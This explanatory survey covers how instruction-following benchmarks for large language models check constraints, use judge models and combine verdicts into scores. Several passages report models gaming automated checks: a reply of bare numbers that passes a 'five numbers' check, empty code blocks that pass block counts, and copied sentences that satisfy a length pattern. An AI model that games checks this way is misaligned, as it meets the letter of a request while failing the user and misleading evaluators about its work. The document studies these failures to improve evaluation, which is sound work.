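# Instruction-following and constraint satisfaction in large language models: how it is measured and where models fail

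## What is a constraint, and how did testing for constraints begin?

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Instruction following is their ability to do what a user asks in the way the user asks. A request usually names a task, such as summarising a report, and adds conditions on the answer, such as its length, format, tone, or what it must leave out. Each condition is a constraint, a requirement that a response either meets or does not meet. Researchers measure instruction following with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a method for scoring the responses.

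A property manager might send a model this request:

> Write a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Address it to the tenants of Block B. Keep it under 80 words, use a friendly tone, and use no exclamation marks.

The request for a notice about a water cut sets five constraints: the day and time, the addressee, the length, the tone and the punctuation. Some matter more than others. A notice with the wrong day is worse than no notice, and one sent to Block C leaves Block B without warning, but a notice that runs to 85 words or ends with an exclamation mark does little harm. The day and time and the addressee are therefore primary requirements, the constraints that an annotator (a person who labels test data) judges essential to the user. The length, tone and punctuation are secondary.

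### The task and its constraints

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) describe a test item as a task *t* plus one or more output constraints *c*. The task and the constraints can conflict, as in their example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. They report that many models favour the task, while those trained on such constraints tend to favour the constraint.

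Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show how far that can go in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They gave the model DeepSeek V4 Pro the same question with and without a constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. Without the constraint, the model wrote a substantive explanation, which a panel of three other models rated 9.33 out of 10. With it, the whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program that checked the constraint passed this response because it contains five numbers, but the panel rated it 2.00.

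Benchmarks draw the line between task and constraint in different places. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates accuracy, which is whether the core output is right, from compliance, which is whether the text obeys the rules on format, style and structure. A response can have either without the other. The same constraint can then be attached to many tasks, so that a low score suggests poor instruction following rather than weak knowledge of the subject. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a test does not check whether the text contains what it should. It defines instruction following as satisfying explicit constraints while still performing the task, and its benchmark counts the required content of each section as a constraint, so a well-formatted document with nothing in it scores close to zero. This definition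 fits the tenants' notice better, because if only form counted, a friendly notice of 60 words that gave Thursday as the day would pass.

A constraint also has a scope, the stretch of text it applies to. Goldstein and colleagues point out that asking for a paragraph in French somewhere in a document differs from asking for section 2.1 in French. All five constraints on the notice apply to the whole text, as do the constraints in the benchmarks that came before Goldstein's.

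### Programs, checklists and judge models

A verifiable constraint is one that a program can check. For example, a program can count the words in a text or search it for exclamation marks, and it will get the same result every time. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark on verifiable constraints because, it notes, the standard for success is unclear for an instruction such as "write with a funny tone". A funny or friendly tone is a semantic constraint, which needs a reader's judgement. The wording of an instruction determines which kind of constraint it sets. "Be polite" needs a reader, while a program can check "include the word *please*", though that instruction asks for much less.

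For semantic constraints evaluators write a checklist, a list of yes/no questions with one question per constraint (some papers say rubric). He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give the reasoning. Scripts cannot easily assess an open-ended request, and neither can a language model without guidance on what to look for, but an evaluator can break the request into criteria that are each fairly easy to verify. A judge model, meaning a language model that answers the checklist questions about another model's response, then takes the criteria one by one. For the notice the checklist has five lines:

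| Question | Who answers it | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the notice give Tuesday, 9 to 12, as the time without water? | judge model | primary |
| Are the tenants of Block B the addressees? | judge model | primary |
| Is the text under 80 words long? | program | secondary |
| Is the tone friendly? | judge model | secondary |
| Is the text free of exclamation marks? | program | secondary |

A program could search for "Tuesday" and "Block B", but it would also accept a notice addressed to Block A about the water in Block B, so the judge model answers the two primary questions here.

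### The first benchmarks

Until the autumn of 2023, most evaluators judged a response as a whole. People, or a strong model in their place, picked the better of two answers or gave a single score. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, and that a score of three out of five does not show which part of the request the response failed to meet.

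IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023, uses only verifiable constraints, meaning ones that a program can check. It has 25 types of constraint in nine groups, including keywords, length, letter case, punctuation and detectable formats such as JSON, a notation for structured data. Each type is a template with slots to fill, so "Answer with at most {N} words" gives a different constraint for each value of N. The wording also varies.

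Zhou and colleagues created their test prompts in four steps. They appended one to three random constraints to a base prompt such as "write an essay", used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed, used it again to rephrase the remaining prompts, and then read and edited every prompt by hand. They added the last three steps because appending constraints alone produced conflicts, such as a demand for five paragraphs and a limit of 20 words, and repetitive phrasing, so a good score might only have meant that a model could handle one phrasing. The process produced 541 prompts, with an average of 1.54 constraints each by the count of Purpura and colleagues.

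Even simple checks can reject a response that follows the instruction. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks prevent an exact match. IFEval therefore reports both strict and loose accuracy. Strict accuracy checks the response as written. Loose accuracy checks eight versions of it, covering every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and counts the constraint as met if any version passes. This can wrongly pass a response that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed. In 2023, by strict accuracy, GPT-4 met all the constraints in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so in 43.1%.

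Work on constraints that programs cannot check had begun a few weeks earlier. In October 2023, *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 820 instructions that grow by one constraint per level, up to five. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films from before 1990. Programs check the responses to closed questions. GPT-4 is the judge model for many of the open ones, and its prompt includes every earlier version of the instruction as well as the final one, so that it can identify which constraint each level added.

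In January 2024, Qin and colleagues made the checklist their main measure, splitting 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which yields eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. The questions allow no partial credit, so a single two-sentence review is enough to fail the one about sentence length. To find out whether the splitting helped, they had three experts rate the responses of five models, first with a mark from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. The experts agreed more often on the questions, especially for the harder instructions. Some questions still require judgement. One of the easier instructions comes with the question of whether a questionnaire is *helpful* to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues concede that people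 will disagree about what that means.

### CFBench's ten types

Zhou and colleagues had picked their 25 types because a program could easily check them or because they seemed common in practice. For *CFBench*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), from the Chinese AI company Baichuan and Peking University, started from what users type. They collected 800,000 queries that people had sent to LLM websites over six months and added more than 300,000 items from standard language-processing tasks such as classification. (These figures come from the paper's appendix; the main text refers loosely to several million instructions.) Filtering by length and removing near-duplicates left about 30,000 instructions. GPT-4 extracted some 5,000 distinct constraints from them, three experts cut these to 1,000, and the team sorted those into ten types with 25 subtypes.

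| Type | What it governs | Example | Number in CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | words, elements or themes that must appear | include the word "beautiful" | 1,385 |
| Numerical | counts of words, sentences, paragraphs or documents | a poem of 50 words | 559 |
| Stylistic | tone, form, audience, an author's manner | a letter in an angry, sarcastic tone | 413 |
| Format | layout and data formats | give the keywords in JSON | 411 |
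| Linguistic | grammar, word forms, sound, variety of language | English in lowercase only | 302 |
| Situation | a role or circumstances to take into account | answer as Confucius | 214 |
| Example | a pattern that sample answers set | two solved cases, then a new one | 197 |
| Inverse | what the response must avoid | stay off political topics | 240 |
| Contradictory | conditions that exclude each other | a five-character quatrain of 1,000 words | 227 |
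| Rule | a procedure that the user lays down | every sum gains 1, so 1+1=3; what is 2+3? | 160 |

In these terms the notice has two content constraints (the day and time, the addressee), a numerical one (the length), a stylistic one (the tone) and an inverse one (no exclamation marks). The types can overlap. A ban on a word, for example, is both a vocabulary constraint and an exclusion. Qin and colleagues, who worked with five types, allowed up to three labels per question for this reason. The ten types also do not match the split between constraints that programs check and those that judge models check. A content constraint may require a particular word, which a program can find, but it may instead require a particular theme, which needs a judge model.

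The contradictory type differs from the others because it describes a relation between constraints, not a kind of constraint. A model can write a five-character quatrain, a Chinese verse form of four lines with five characters each, or it can write 1,000 words, but it cannot do both in the same response. Zhou and colleagues had removed such combinations from IFEval. Zhang and colleagues kept them, arguing that they are common in the query logs and easy to overlook.

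CFBench consists of 1,000 requests in Chinese, half from everyday scenarios and half from language-processing tasks, with an average of 4.24 constraints each. The team balanced the constraint types when selecting requests, so the counts do not show how often users ask for each type. Nine annotators, chosen from 21 trainees, prepared the data. Each request has a checklist of questions, which GPT-4o answers as the judge model. The checklist gives the type of each constraint and marks it as primary or secondary, which was new. On average, 1.84 constraints per request are primary, so more than half of what the user asks for in a typical request is secondary, as in the tenants' notice.

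### Why single constraints stopped being informative

IFEval prompts contain 1.54 constraints on average, so a model's score mostly reflects how it handles one or two constraints at a time. That was a sensible place to start in 2023, but the scores soon became much less informative. Pyatkin and colleagues reported in July 2025 that even models with two billion parameters, very small by current standards, scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models scored below 50% on IFBench, a test of the same design with 58 new types of constraint. High IFEval scores evidently depended a good deal on familiarity with its 25 types of constraint.

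Adding new types of constraint does not fix the other weakness, which is that success on single constraints poorly predicts success on several together. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to twelve verifiable constraints at a time and found that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly the product of the separate chances. If a model scored 90% on each of the notice's five constraints when tested on one at a time, it would meet all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the property manager would have to correct about two notices in five.

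Real requests look more like the notice than like an IFEval prompt. Users often combine several constraints and add more as a conversation goes on, according to *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), while most tasks in the older benchmarks have one or two. Test builders have responded by adding more. He and colleagues include at least six instructions per request in the single-turn part of their benchmark, Purpura and colleagues include up to 20, and Goldstein and colleagues up to 80. Tests with few constraints are still in use. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used platform for comparing models, assesses instruction following by IFBench scores alone, and no prompt in IFBench has more than two constraints.

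## How is a single constraint checked?

An evaluator has to check separately whether a response meets each constraint in the request. A short program can check some constraints. The others need a judge model, and researchers have to test that model's verdicts too.

### Checking with a program

The notice about the water cut had to stay under 80 words. To check this, a program isolates the text to be scored, splits it into words, counts them, and returns a pass if there are fewer than 80 and a fail otherwise.

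The comparison is the only trivial part of the check. For the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), a benchmark that uses only programs, Vasileva asks models to put the final answer between two tags, and the program scores the text between the last such pair. If the tags are missing, it scores the whole response, including any reasoning the model wrote first. It also strips bold, italics and headings. The program counts any run of characters between spaces as a word, so "state-of-the-art" is one word, and the instruction tells the model this. Another benchmark could reasonably count it as four, and a 79-word notice containing the term would then have 82 words and fail.

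CSE's programs also return a score for near misses. A 48-word text with a 50-word target scores about 0.96 but still fails.

### Strict and loose accuracy

IFEval reports two accuracy figures because it is hard to isolate the text a constraint applies to. Suppose a model answers the property manager with the line "Sure, here is your notice!" and then a faultless notice. The response breaks the ban on exclamation marks under strict accuracy. Loose accuracy also checks versions of the response with the first or last line removed, so it counts the constraint as met. The loose result seems right, since the greeting isn't part of the notice.

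But the same cuts also excuse a notice that itself ends with "Thank you for your patience!" on a line of its own.

The choice between strict and loose checking can move a score by several points. IFBench also reports both figures, and Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on it. The share of prompts with every constraint met was between 0.7 and 6.0 points higher under loose checking. Qwen3.5 27B gained the least, going from 44.0% to 44.7%, and Gemma 4 12B gained the most, going from 37.0% to 43.0%. Qwen3.5 27B was slightly ahead of Qwen3.6 27B on strict accuracy and slightly behind it on loose accuracy. Neither lead means much, because with only 300 prompts, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way.

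### Asking a judge model

A judge model receives a prompt with the user's request, the response and one or more checklist questions, such as "Is the tone of the notice friendly?" The judge writes an answer, and a small program extracts the yes or no. The prompt also sets rules for judging. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to assess each constraint independently, assume nothing the text does not state, and give no credit for fluent writing when the response breaks a constraint.

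Evaluators ask for different kinds of verdict. Xu and colleagues ask for yes or no, while Lee and colleagues also allow "partial". Purpura and colleagues ask for a mark from 1 to 10 and pass any response that gets at least half marks.

### How far judges agree with each other

Xu and colleagues had three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) evaluate the same responses, which came from 14 models and covered 1,471 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each judge found that the response met every constraint, for five of the 14 models.

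| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.2 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

A model's score differed by 7.1 points on average, and by 8.7 at most, between the most lenient judge and the strictest. Opus 4.6 was the most lenient for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, by only 1.8 points, so changing the judge can affect a score more than changing the model. But the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was at least 0.97 for every pair of judges, where 1 means the same order.

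A judge might favour its own responses. GPT-OSS 120B gave itself 2.8 points more than the other two judges did on average, but the gap was even larger for Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 32B, two unrelated weak models, so Xu and colleagues see no clear sign of self-preference. The two judges other than Opus 4.6 ranked the top five models in the same order. Opus 4.6 differed only in placing Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same company, above the two Gemini models, which is weak evidence of favouritism.

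Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of the individual checklist items. A program decided a fifth of these items, so the judges could not differ on them. On the rest, any two judges agreed 92.7–94.5% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53–0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both figures can be true because about 90% of the items pass under any judge. Imagine 1,000 items and two judges that each say yes to 92% of them, at random and without reading the responses. Both say yes on about 846 items (0.92 × 0.92) and both say no on about 6 (0.08 × 0.08), so they agree on roughly 853. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the closest pair, agreed on 945 in 1,000. Chance left 147 possible agreements open, and the real judges secured 92 of them:

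κ = (0.945 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.63

Xu and colleagues, using the exact pass rates, arrive at 0.64.

The disagreements matter most when a judge reports a broken constraint. In the hypothetical case, each judge returns "no" for 80 items. If the 55 disagreements split evenly, both judges return "no" for only 52 or 53 of the same items. So when one judge returns "no", the other does too about two times in three. Over thousands of items these differences largely average out, which would explain the stable ranking, but a single "no" doesn't prove that the response failed, because another judge will often return "yes".

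### How often judges are right

Some researchers compare model judges' verdicts with human labels, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. Purpura and colleagues had two experts check 250 responses that GPT-4o-mini had judged on semantic constraints. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, built a larger test from items that are difficult for judge models. They took requests and checklists from six existing benchmarks, generated responses with open-weight models, and had four judge models answer each checklist. They discarded every item on which all four agreed. The four models then judged the remaining items one at a time and gave reasons. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the Easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the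 rest using the four judges' reasons. The 1,452 items on which these two agreed became the Hard set.

The test scores a judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on items whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on items whose correct answer is no. A judge that always answers yes therefore scores 50%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.4% on the Easy set but 56.0% on the Hard set, only slightly better than chance. On the Hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

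The test is hard partly because it leaves out all the items on which judges agreed from the start, so accuracy on an ordinary checklist should be much higher. The lead of o3 is also suspect because that model helped set the Hard labels. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a 160-item sample, so even a judge that always matched the annotators would score only about 85%.

Pan and colleagues' more practical result concerns how to ask the questions. They compared sending the whole checklist in one call with sending each question separately, and asking for only a verdict with asking for written reasons first. The table gives balanced accuracy on a mixture of Easy and Hard items.

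| How the judge gets the questions | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdict only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One question per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One question per call, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The best method, which asks about each constraint in a separate call and requires reasons, also brings judges closer together. Pan and colleagues had three models judge the same set of CFBench responses. With the whole checklist in one call and no reasons, GPT-4o found that the responses met 80% of the constraints, while GPT-5.1 found 55%. With separate questions and reasons, the three judges' figures ranged from 62% to 74%. CFBench uses GPT-4o as its judge, so scores on that benchmark may well be too high. The drawback of separate questions is that a request with ten constraints needs ten calls. Xu and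 colleagues sent all of a task's questions in one call, which may explain part of the disagreement among their three judges.

### Judges that say yes too easily

Lee and colleagues tested judges on a more ordinary mix of items. They took 141 requests with 653 constraints from two older benchmarks and had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write the responses, because a stronger one would have met nearly every constraint. People then labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". One request asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree", so that constraint is labelled "no".

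The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right label for 85.8% of the constraints. A judge that always answered yes would be right for 85.0% of them, because 555 of the labels are yes, 65 are no and 33 are partial. Only three of the eleven judge set-ups scored higher than 85.0%.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases that the judge finds with the share of its uses of the label that are correct. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 across the three labels. A judge that always answered yes would score about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.64, so the judges do detect a fair number of failures. They are weakest on partly met constraints, which most judges label yes more often than partial. A benchmark that allows only yes and no would presumably count many of these as passes.

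The judges were not fully stable either. Lee and colleagues asked each one the same questions five times, with the usual randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of the constraints, GPT-5.2 without reasoning on 9.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, on 35.4%. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 more accurate but less stable, and it changed its verdict on 14.7% of the constraints. Reordering the constraints or the parts of the prompt also changed some verdicts, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

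In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency. Their benchmark uses constraints from real conversations, such as a ban on pronouns or a demand for snarky answers. To choose a judge, they paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each write two answers per pair, one meant to obey the constraint and one meant to violate it. Four candidate judges recognised 98.1–98.8% of the violations but accepted only 84.9–91.1% of the answers meant to obey.

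The two results are compatible, because answers written to break a rule break it plainly, while the failures in MCJudgeBench were accidental and some were slight. Canaverde and colleagues' test was also easier because they had removed constraints on which judges often disagreed, and three of the four candidate judges had done that filtering. Some of the answers labeled as compliant that the judges rejected may really have failed, because the team inspected only a subset by hand. If the labels are right, the judge they selected, GPT-OSS 120B, would give a model that never broke a constraint a score of about 88%.

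### Where programs go wrong

A program returns the same result every time it checks a response, but that result can still be wrong. The DeepSeek answer that consisted of only five numbers passed its check, and Vasileva found the same problem on a larger scale in CSE. One CSE constraint requires an exact number of fenced code blocks, which are passages set off by a line of three backticks above and below. In 82.4% of the responses that passed, the blocks were empty. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The check's written specification requires non-empty blocks, but the program evidently failed to enforce this.

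Such responses do follow the instruction literally, since it specifies the number of code blocks but not their content, and a short essay on renewable energy has little use for code. But a user who asks for code blocks presumably wants code in them. Another CSE constraint requires the word counts of successive sentences to read the same forwards and backwards. In 19.4% of the responses that passed, the model met this constraint by copying its own sentences. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 83.3% of its passes and the Claude models in 8% or fewer, so a check that accepts copied sentences can favour some models over others.

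Programs also reject good answers. Vasileva audited all 55,962 failures in an earlier version of CSE with 30 constraints and found that 5,733 (10.2%) were doubtful or wrong. In nearly two thirds of these cases, the model had met the constraint and then added a remark that broke it, such as a note that it had avoided the letter "j". Some of those verdicts might be right on a literal reading, since the instruction bans the letter from the whole response. Others were plainly wrong. When a model put the first letter of each sentence in bold to highlight an acrostic, the program checked the asterisk instead of the letter. It also treated the full stop after "1." in a numbered list as the end of a sentence. Of the 189 logic puzzles, 106 had more than one solution, but the program accepted only one for each.

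The answer tags in the current version fix most of this, but they also introduced an error. Some models quote the instruction about tags before they answer, and the program originally read the first pair of tags in a response instead of the last, so it mistook the quoted tags for the answer. This affected more than 7,500 verdicts before Vasileva corrected the program and rescored the responses.

A fault in a checking program affects every response with the same feature, so its errors don't average out as a judge's inconsistent verdicts do. It also often affects one model more than the others. In the earlier version, for example, notes about the banned letter accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on that constraint. Once someone finds the fault, though, it is easy to correct, and the new verdicts are again the same for everyone.

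### Which method suits which constraint

Programs should check counts, required words, banned letters and data formats such as JSON. Judges can be surprisingly poor at these checks. In the test by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 68.7% of the questions about quantities and 61.3% of those about order. GPT-OSS 120B scored 94.7% on order, but a program is cheaper and gives the same verdict every time. Whoever writes the program still has to define what counts as a word or a sentence, and the prompt should state that definition, as CSE's instructions do for words.

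Checking tone, audience, role or relevance requires a judge model, preferably one that answers one question at a time and gives its reasons before each answer. Even then, some constraints are hard to judge. Pan and colleagues compared four judges on whether a response keeps to an assigned role, and none was right more than 82% of the time. For this kind of constraint, Xu and colleagues average the scores of three judges and compare models only when the same judges scored them.

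Using a program to check such a constraint can make the result meaningless. Purpura and colleagues use programs to check form and vocabulary and a judge to check meaning, but they check "use positive language" with a program. Every model they tested met this constraint at least 99.5% of the time. A check that models almost always pass can't distinguish between them, though they may be that good at sounding positive.

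Some constraints need both a program and a judge model. A program can count the code blocks, while a judge model decides whether the code serves the request. For the tenants' notice, a program could first search for "Block B" and fail any text that lacks it. The judge model would then decide whether the notice addresses the tenants of Block B.

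## How are several verdicts combined into one score?

Suppose a model writes the property manager a 92-word notice. It gives the right day and time, addresses the tenants of Block B, sounds friendly and has no exclamation marks, so it passes four of the five checks and fails the word count. Of the two most common scores, one gives the notice 80%, the share of constraints it meets, and the other counts it as a failure because it doesn't do everything the manager asked.

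The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the average share of constraints that the responses meet. The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of requests for which the response meets every constraint. Zhang and colleagues use both for CFBench. Take *m* requests, let request *i* have *nᵢ* constraints, and let *sᵢⱼ* be 1 if the response meets constraint *j* of that request and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

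CSR = (1/m) · Σᵢ [ (1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

ISR = (1/m) · Σᵢ [ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

Π denotes the product of the verdicts on one request, so a single 0 makes the product 0. For the 92-word notice, CSR is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8 and ISR is 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

Both scores lose information. A rude notice with the wrong day, the wrong block, 92 words and an exclamation mark has an ISR of 0, the same as a notice with only one of those errors. A notice whose only error is giving Thursday as the day also has a CSR of 0.8, though it is useless to the tenants. CFBench's third measure, the priority satisfaction rate (PSR), addresses the second problem by weighting the constraints.

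### Two versions of CSR

Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of constraints met for each request, then average those shares. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of requests with conflicting constraints, also reports a CSR, but divides the number of constraints met across the whole test by the total number of constraints.

The two versions differ when some requests have more constraints than others. Say the manager also asks for an email subject line of at most six words, and the model writes eight. This second request has one constraint, and the response fails it.

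| | Constraints met | Constraints set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Subject line | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| CSR averaged per request | | | 0.40 |
| CSR pooled over all constraints | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

Averaging per request gives the subject line as much weight as the notice, while pooling gives it a fifth of the notice's weight. Either can be reasonable, but the same responses may get a CSR of 0.40 in a paper that averages per request and 0.67 in one that pools.

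The difference matters in InFoBench, whose main measure, the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR), is the same as pooled CSR. Qin and colleagues divided their instructions into an Easy Set and a Hard Set. The Hard Set contains about half of the instructions (248 of 500) but 69% of the checklist questions (1,560 of 2,250). A model that met 90% of the constraints in every Easy instruction and 70% in every Hard one would have a DRFR of 0.76 but a per-request average of 0.80. Qin and colleagues used a per-request version when they compared the checklist with experts' marks, because each mark applied to one response.

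Pooling can also make CSR lower than ISR. If a model meets the only constraint of one request and none of the ten constraints of another, ISR is 0.5 and the pooled CSR is 1/11, or about 0.09. CSR averaged per request is never lower than ISR, because a request adds 1 to the ISR count only if its share of constraints met is also 1.

Something similar seems to have happened in Vasileva's results, where each request has between one and twelve constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 22.4% on both ISR and CSR. Averaging CSR per request would make the two equal only if the model met either all or none of the constraints in every request, so the CSR figures are presumably pooled. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third of 15 models by ISR but eleventh by CSR. Vasileva attributes differences in the gap between the two scores to how often each model's failures occur in the same requests, but pooling could explain part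 of them. Pooling gives more weight to requests with more constraints, so it lowers the CSR of a model that does well on short requests and badly on long ones.

### The same measure under different names

Most papers report some version of CSR, ISR or both, but few use those names. Newer benchmarks often take their terms from older ones. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) uses the terms of IFEval, and *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) uses those of FollowBench.

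| Source | Share of constraints met (CSR) | Share of requests fully met (ISR) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (CFBench) | constraint satisfaction rate, per request | instruction satisfaction rate |
| He, Zhang and colleagues (ConInstruct) | constraint satisfaction rate, pooled | – |
| Qin and colleagues (InFoBench) | decomposed requirements following ratio, pooled | – |
| Zhou and colleagues (IFEval) | instruction-level accuracy, pooled | prompt-level accuracy |
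| Jiang and colleagues (FollowBench) | soft satisfaction rate | hard satisfaction rate |
| Xu and colleagues (COMPLEXIF) | constraint-level pass rate, pooled | task-level pass rate |
| Vasileva (CSE) | marginal CSR (mCSR) | strict CSR (sCSR) |

The most confusing term is "instruction". In IFEval it means a single constraint, so instruction-level accuracy is the lenient score, whereas in CFBench it means the whole request, so the instruction satisfaction rate is the all-or-nothing score. The strict and loose forms of each IFEval accuracy combine verdicts in the same way.

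### Counting levels

Jiang and colleagues compute the soft and hard satisfaction rates separately for each of FollowBench's five levels. All requests at one level have the same number of constraints, so pooling all the verdicts gives the same soft rate as averaging per request. At level 1, the soft and hard rates are also equal because each request has only one constraint. At level 5, GPT-4 had a soft rate of 72.3% and a hard rate of 61.9% in 2023, while ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, had 45.0% and 21.4%.

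Jiang and colleagues also report consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), the number of consecutive levels, starting from level 1, at which the response meets every constraint. They average this number over all starting requests. If a model passes levels 1 and 2 of the film request, fails level 3 and passes levels 4 and 5, its CSL for that request is 2. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 and ChatGLM3-6B averaged 1.6.

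CSL is convenient to interpret because it estimates how many constraints a user can add before the model first fails. But it ignores everything after that failure, and models often recover. Jiang and colleagues found that failure at one level went with failure at higher levels only 42.2% of the time for GPT-4 and 64.0% for ChatGLM3-6B. A low CSL may therefore reflect one unlucky response early in the sequence.

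### Constraints that depend on each other

The measures so far treat each verdict separately. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives credit for work that no longer matters. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, includes requests with conditions. One asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Other requests set several tasks in sequence.

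ComplexBench first checks each question on its own. If the answer to a question is no, it then changes the answer to every question that depends on it to no. In a conditional request, the questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose the right branch. In a sequence of tasks, the questions about one task depend on those about the task before it. The final score is the DRFR of the adjusted verdicts.

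Suppose a conditional request has four questions, one about the choice of branch and three about what that branch requires. A response that takes the wrong branch but passes the other three questions scores 3/4 without the rule and 0 with it. The rule can lower CSR, but it can't change ISR, because a response that fails any question already fails the request.

To test the rule, Wen and colleagues had people compare 500 pairs of responses and say which was better or whether they were tied. ComplexBench's scores matched people's judgments on 61.4% of the pairs with the dependency rule and 57.4% without it. Scores from a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10 matched on 51.2%. The rule added about 20 matching pairs, which is modest support for it. It also seems too harsh for some sequences. One example asks for the year the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then the background and then the painting's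 impact. Under the rule, a wrong year would make even a good account of the impact fail.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025), a study of how reasoning affects instruction following, applies the same rule to ComplexBench but reports the proportion of constraints met per instruction. If it averages these proportions across instructions, its scores are not directly comparable with those of Wen and colleagues, which are pooled across instructions.

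Wen and colleagues also used a measure stricter than ISR. A model can pick the right branch by luck, so they wrote groups of requests that differ only in the condition, such as one about the *Mona Lisa* and one about a painting of a galloping horse. The model passes a group only if it meets every constraint in every version. In 2024, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups with conditions nested inside other conditions.

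### What CSR says about ISR

Some papers report only CSR, but a reader can still work out bounds on ISR. Suppose each request has *k* constraints and the model meets each with probability *c*.

The share of responses that meet all the constraints can be at most *c*, the share that meet the first one, because every response that meets them all also meets the first.

For the lower limit, count the failures. The model misses each constraint with probability 1 − *c*, so the chance that it misses at least one is no more than the sum of the *k* separate chances, *k*(1 − *c*). At least 1 − *k*(1 − *c*) of the responses must therefore be free of failures, or 0 if that number is negative:

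max(0, 1 − k(1 − c)) ≤ ISR ≤ c

If the failures are independent, meaning that a miss on one constraint says nothing about the others, the probabilities multiply and ISR = cᵏ.

If a model has *c* = 0.9 on 100 notices with five constraints each, it meets 450 of the 500 constraints. ISR is 0.5 if the 50 misses fall in 50 different notices, because half of the notices are faultless, but 0.9 if the misses all fall in the same ten, because the other 90 are faultless. If failures are independent, the expected ISR is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With the same CSR, the manager could therefore have to correct half of the notices or only a tenth.

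The table gives the limits for requests with five constraints.

| CSR | Lowest possible ISR | ISR with independent failures | Highest possible ISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
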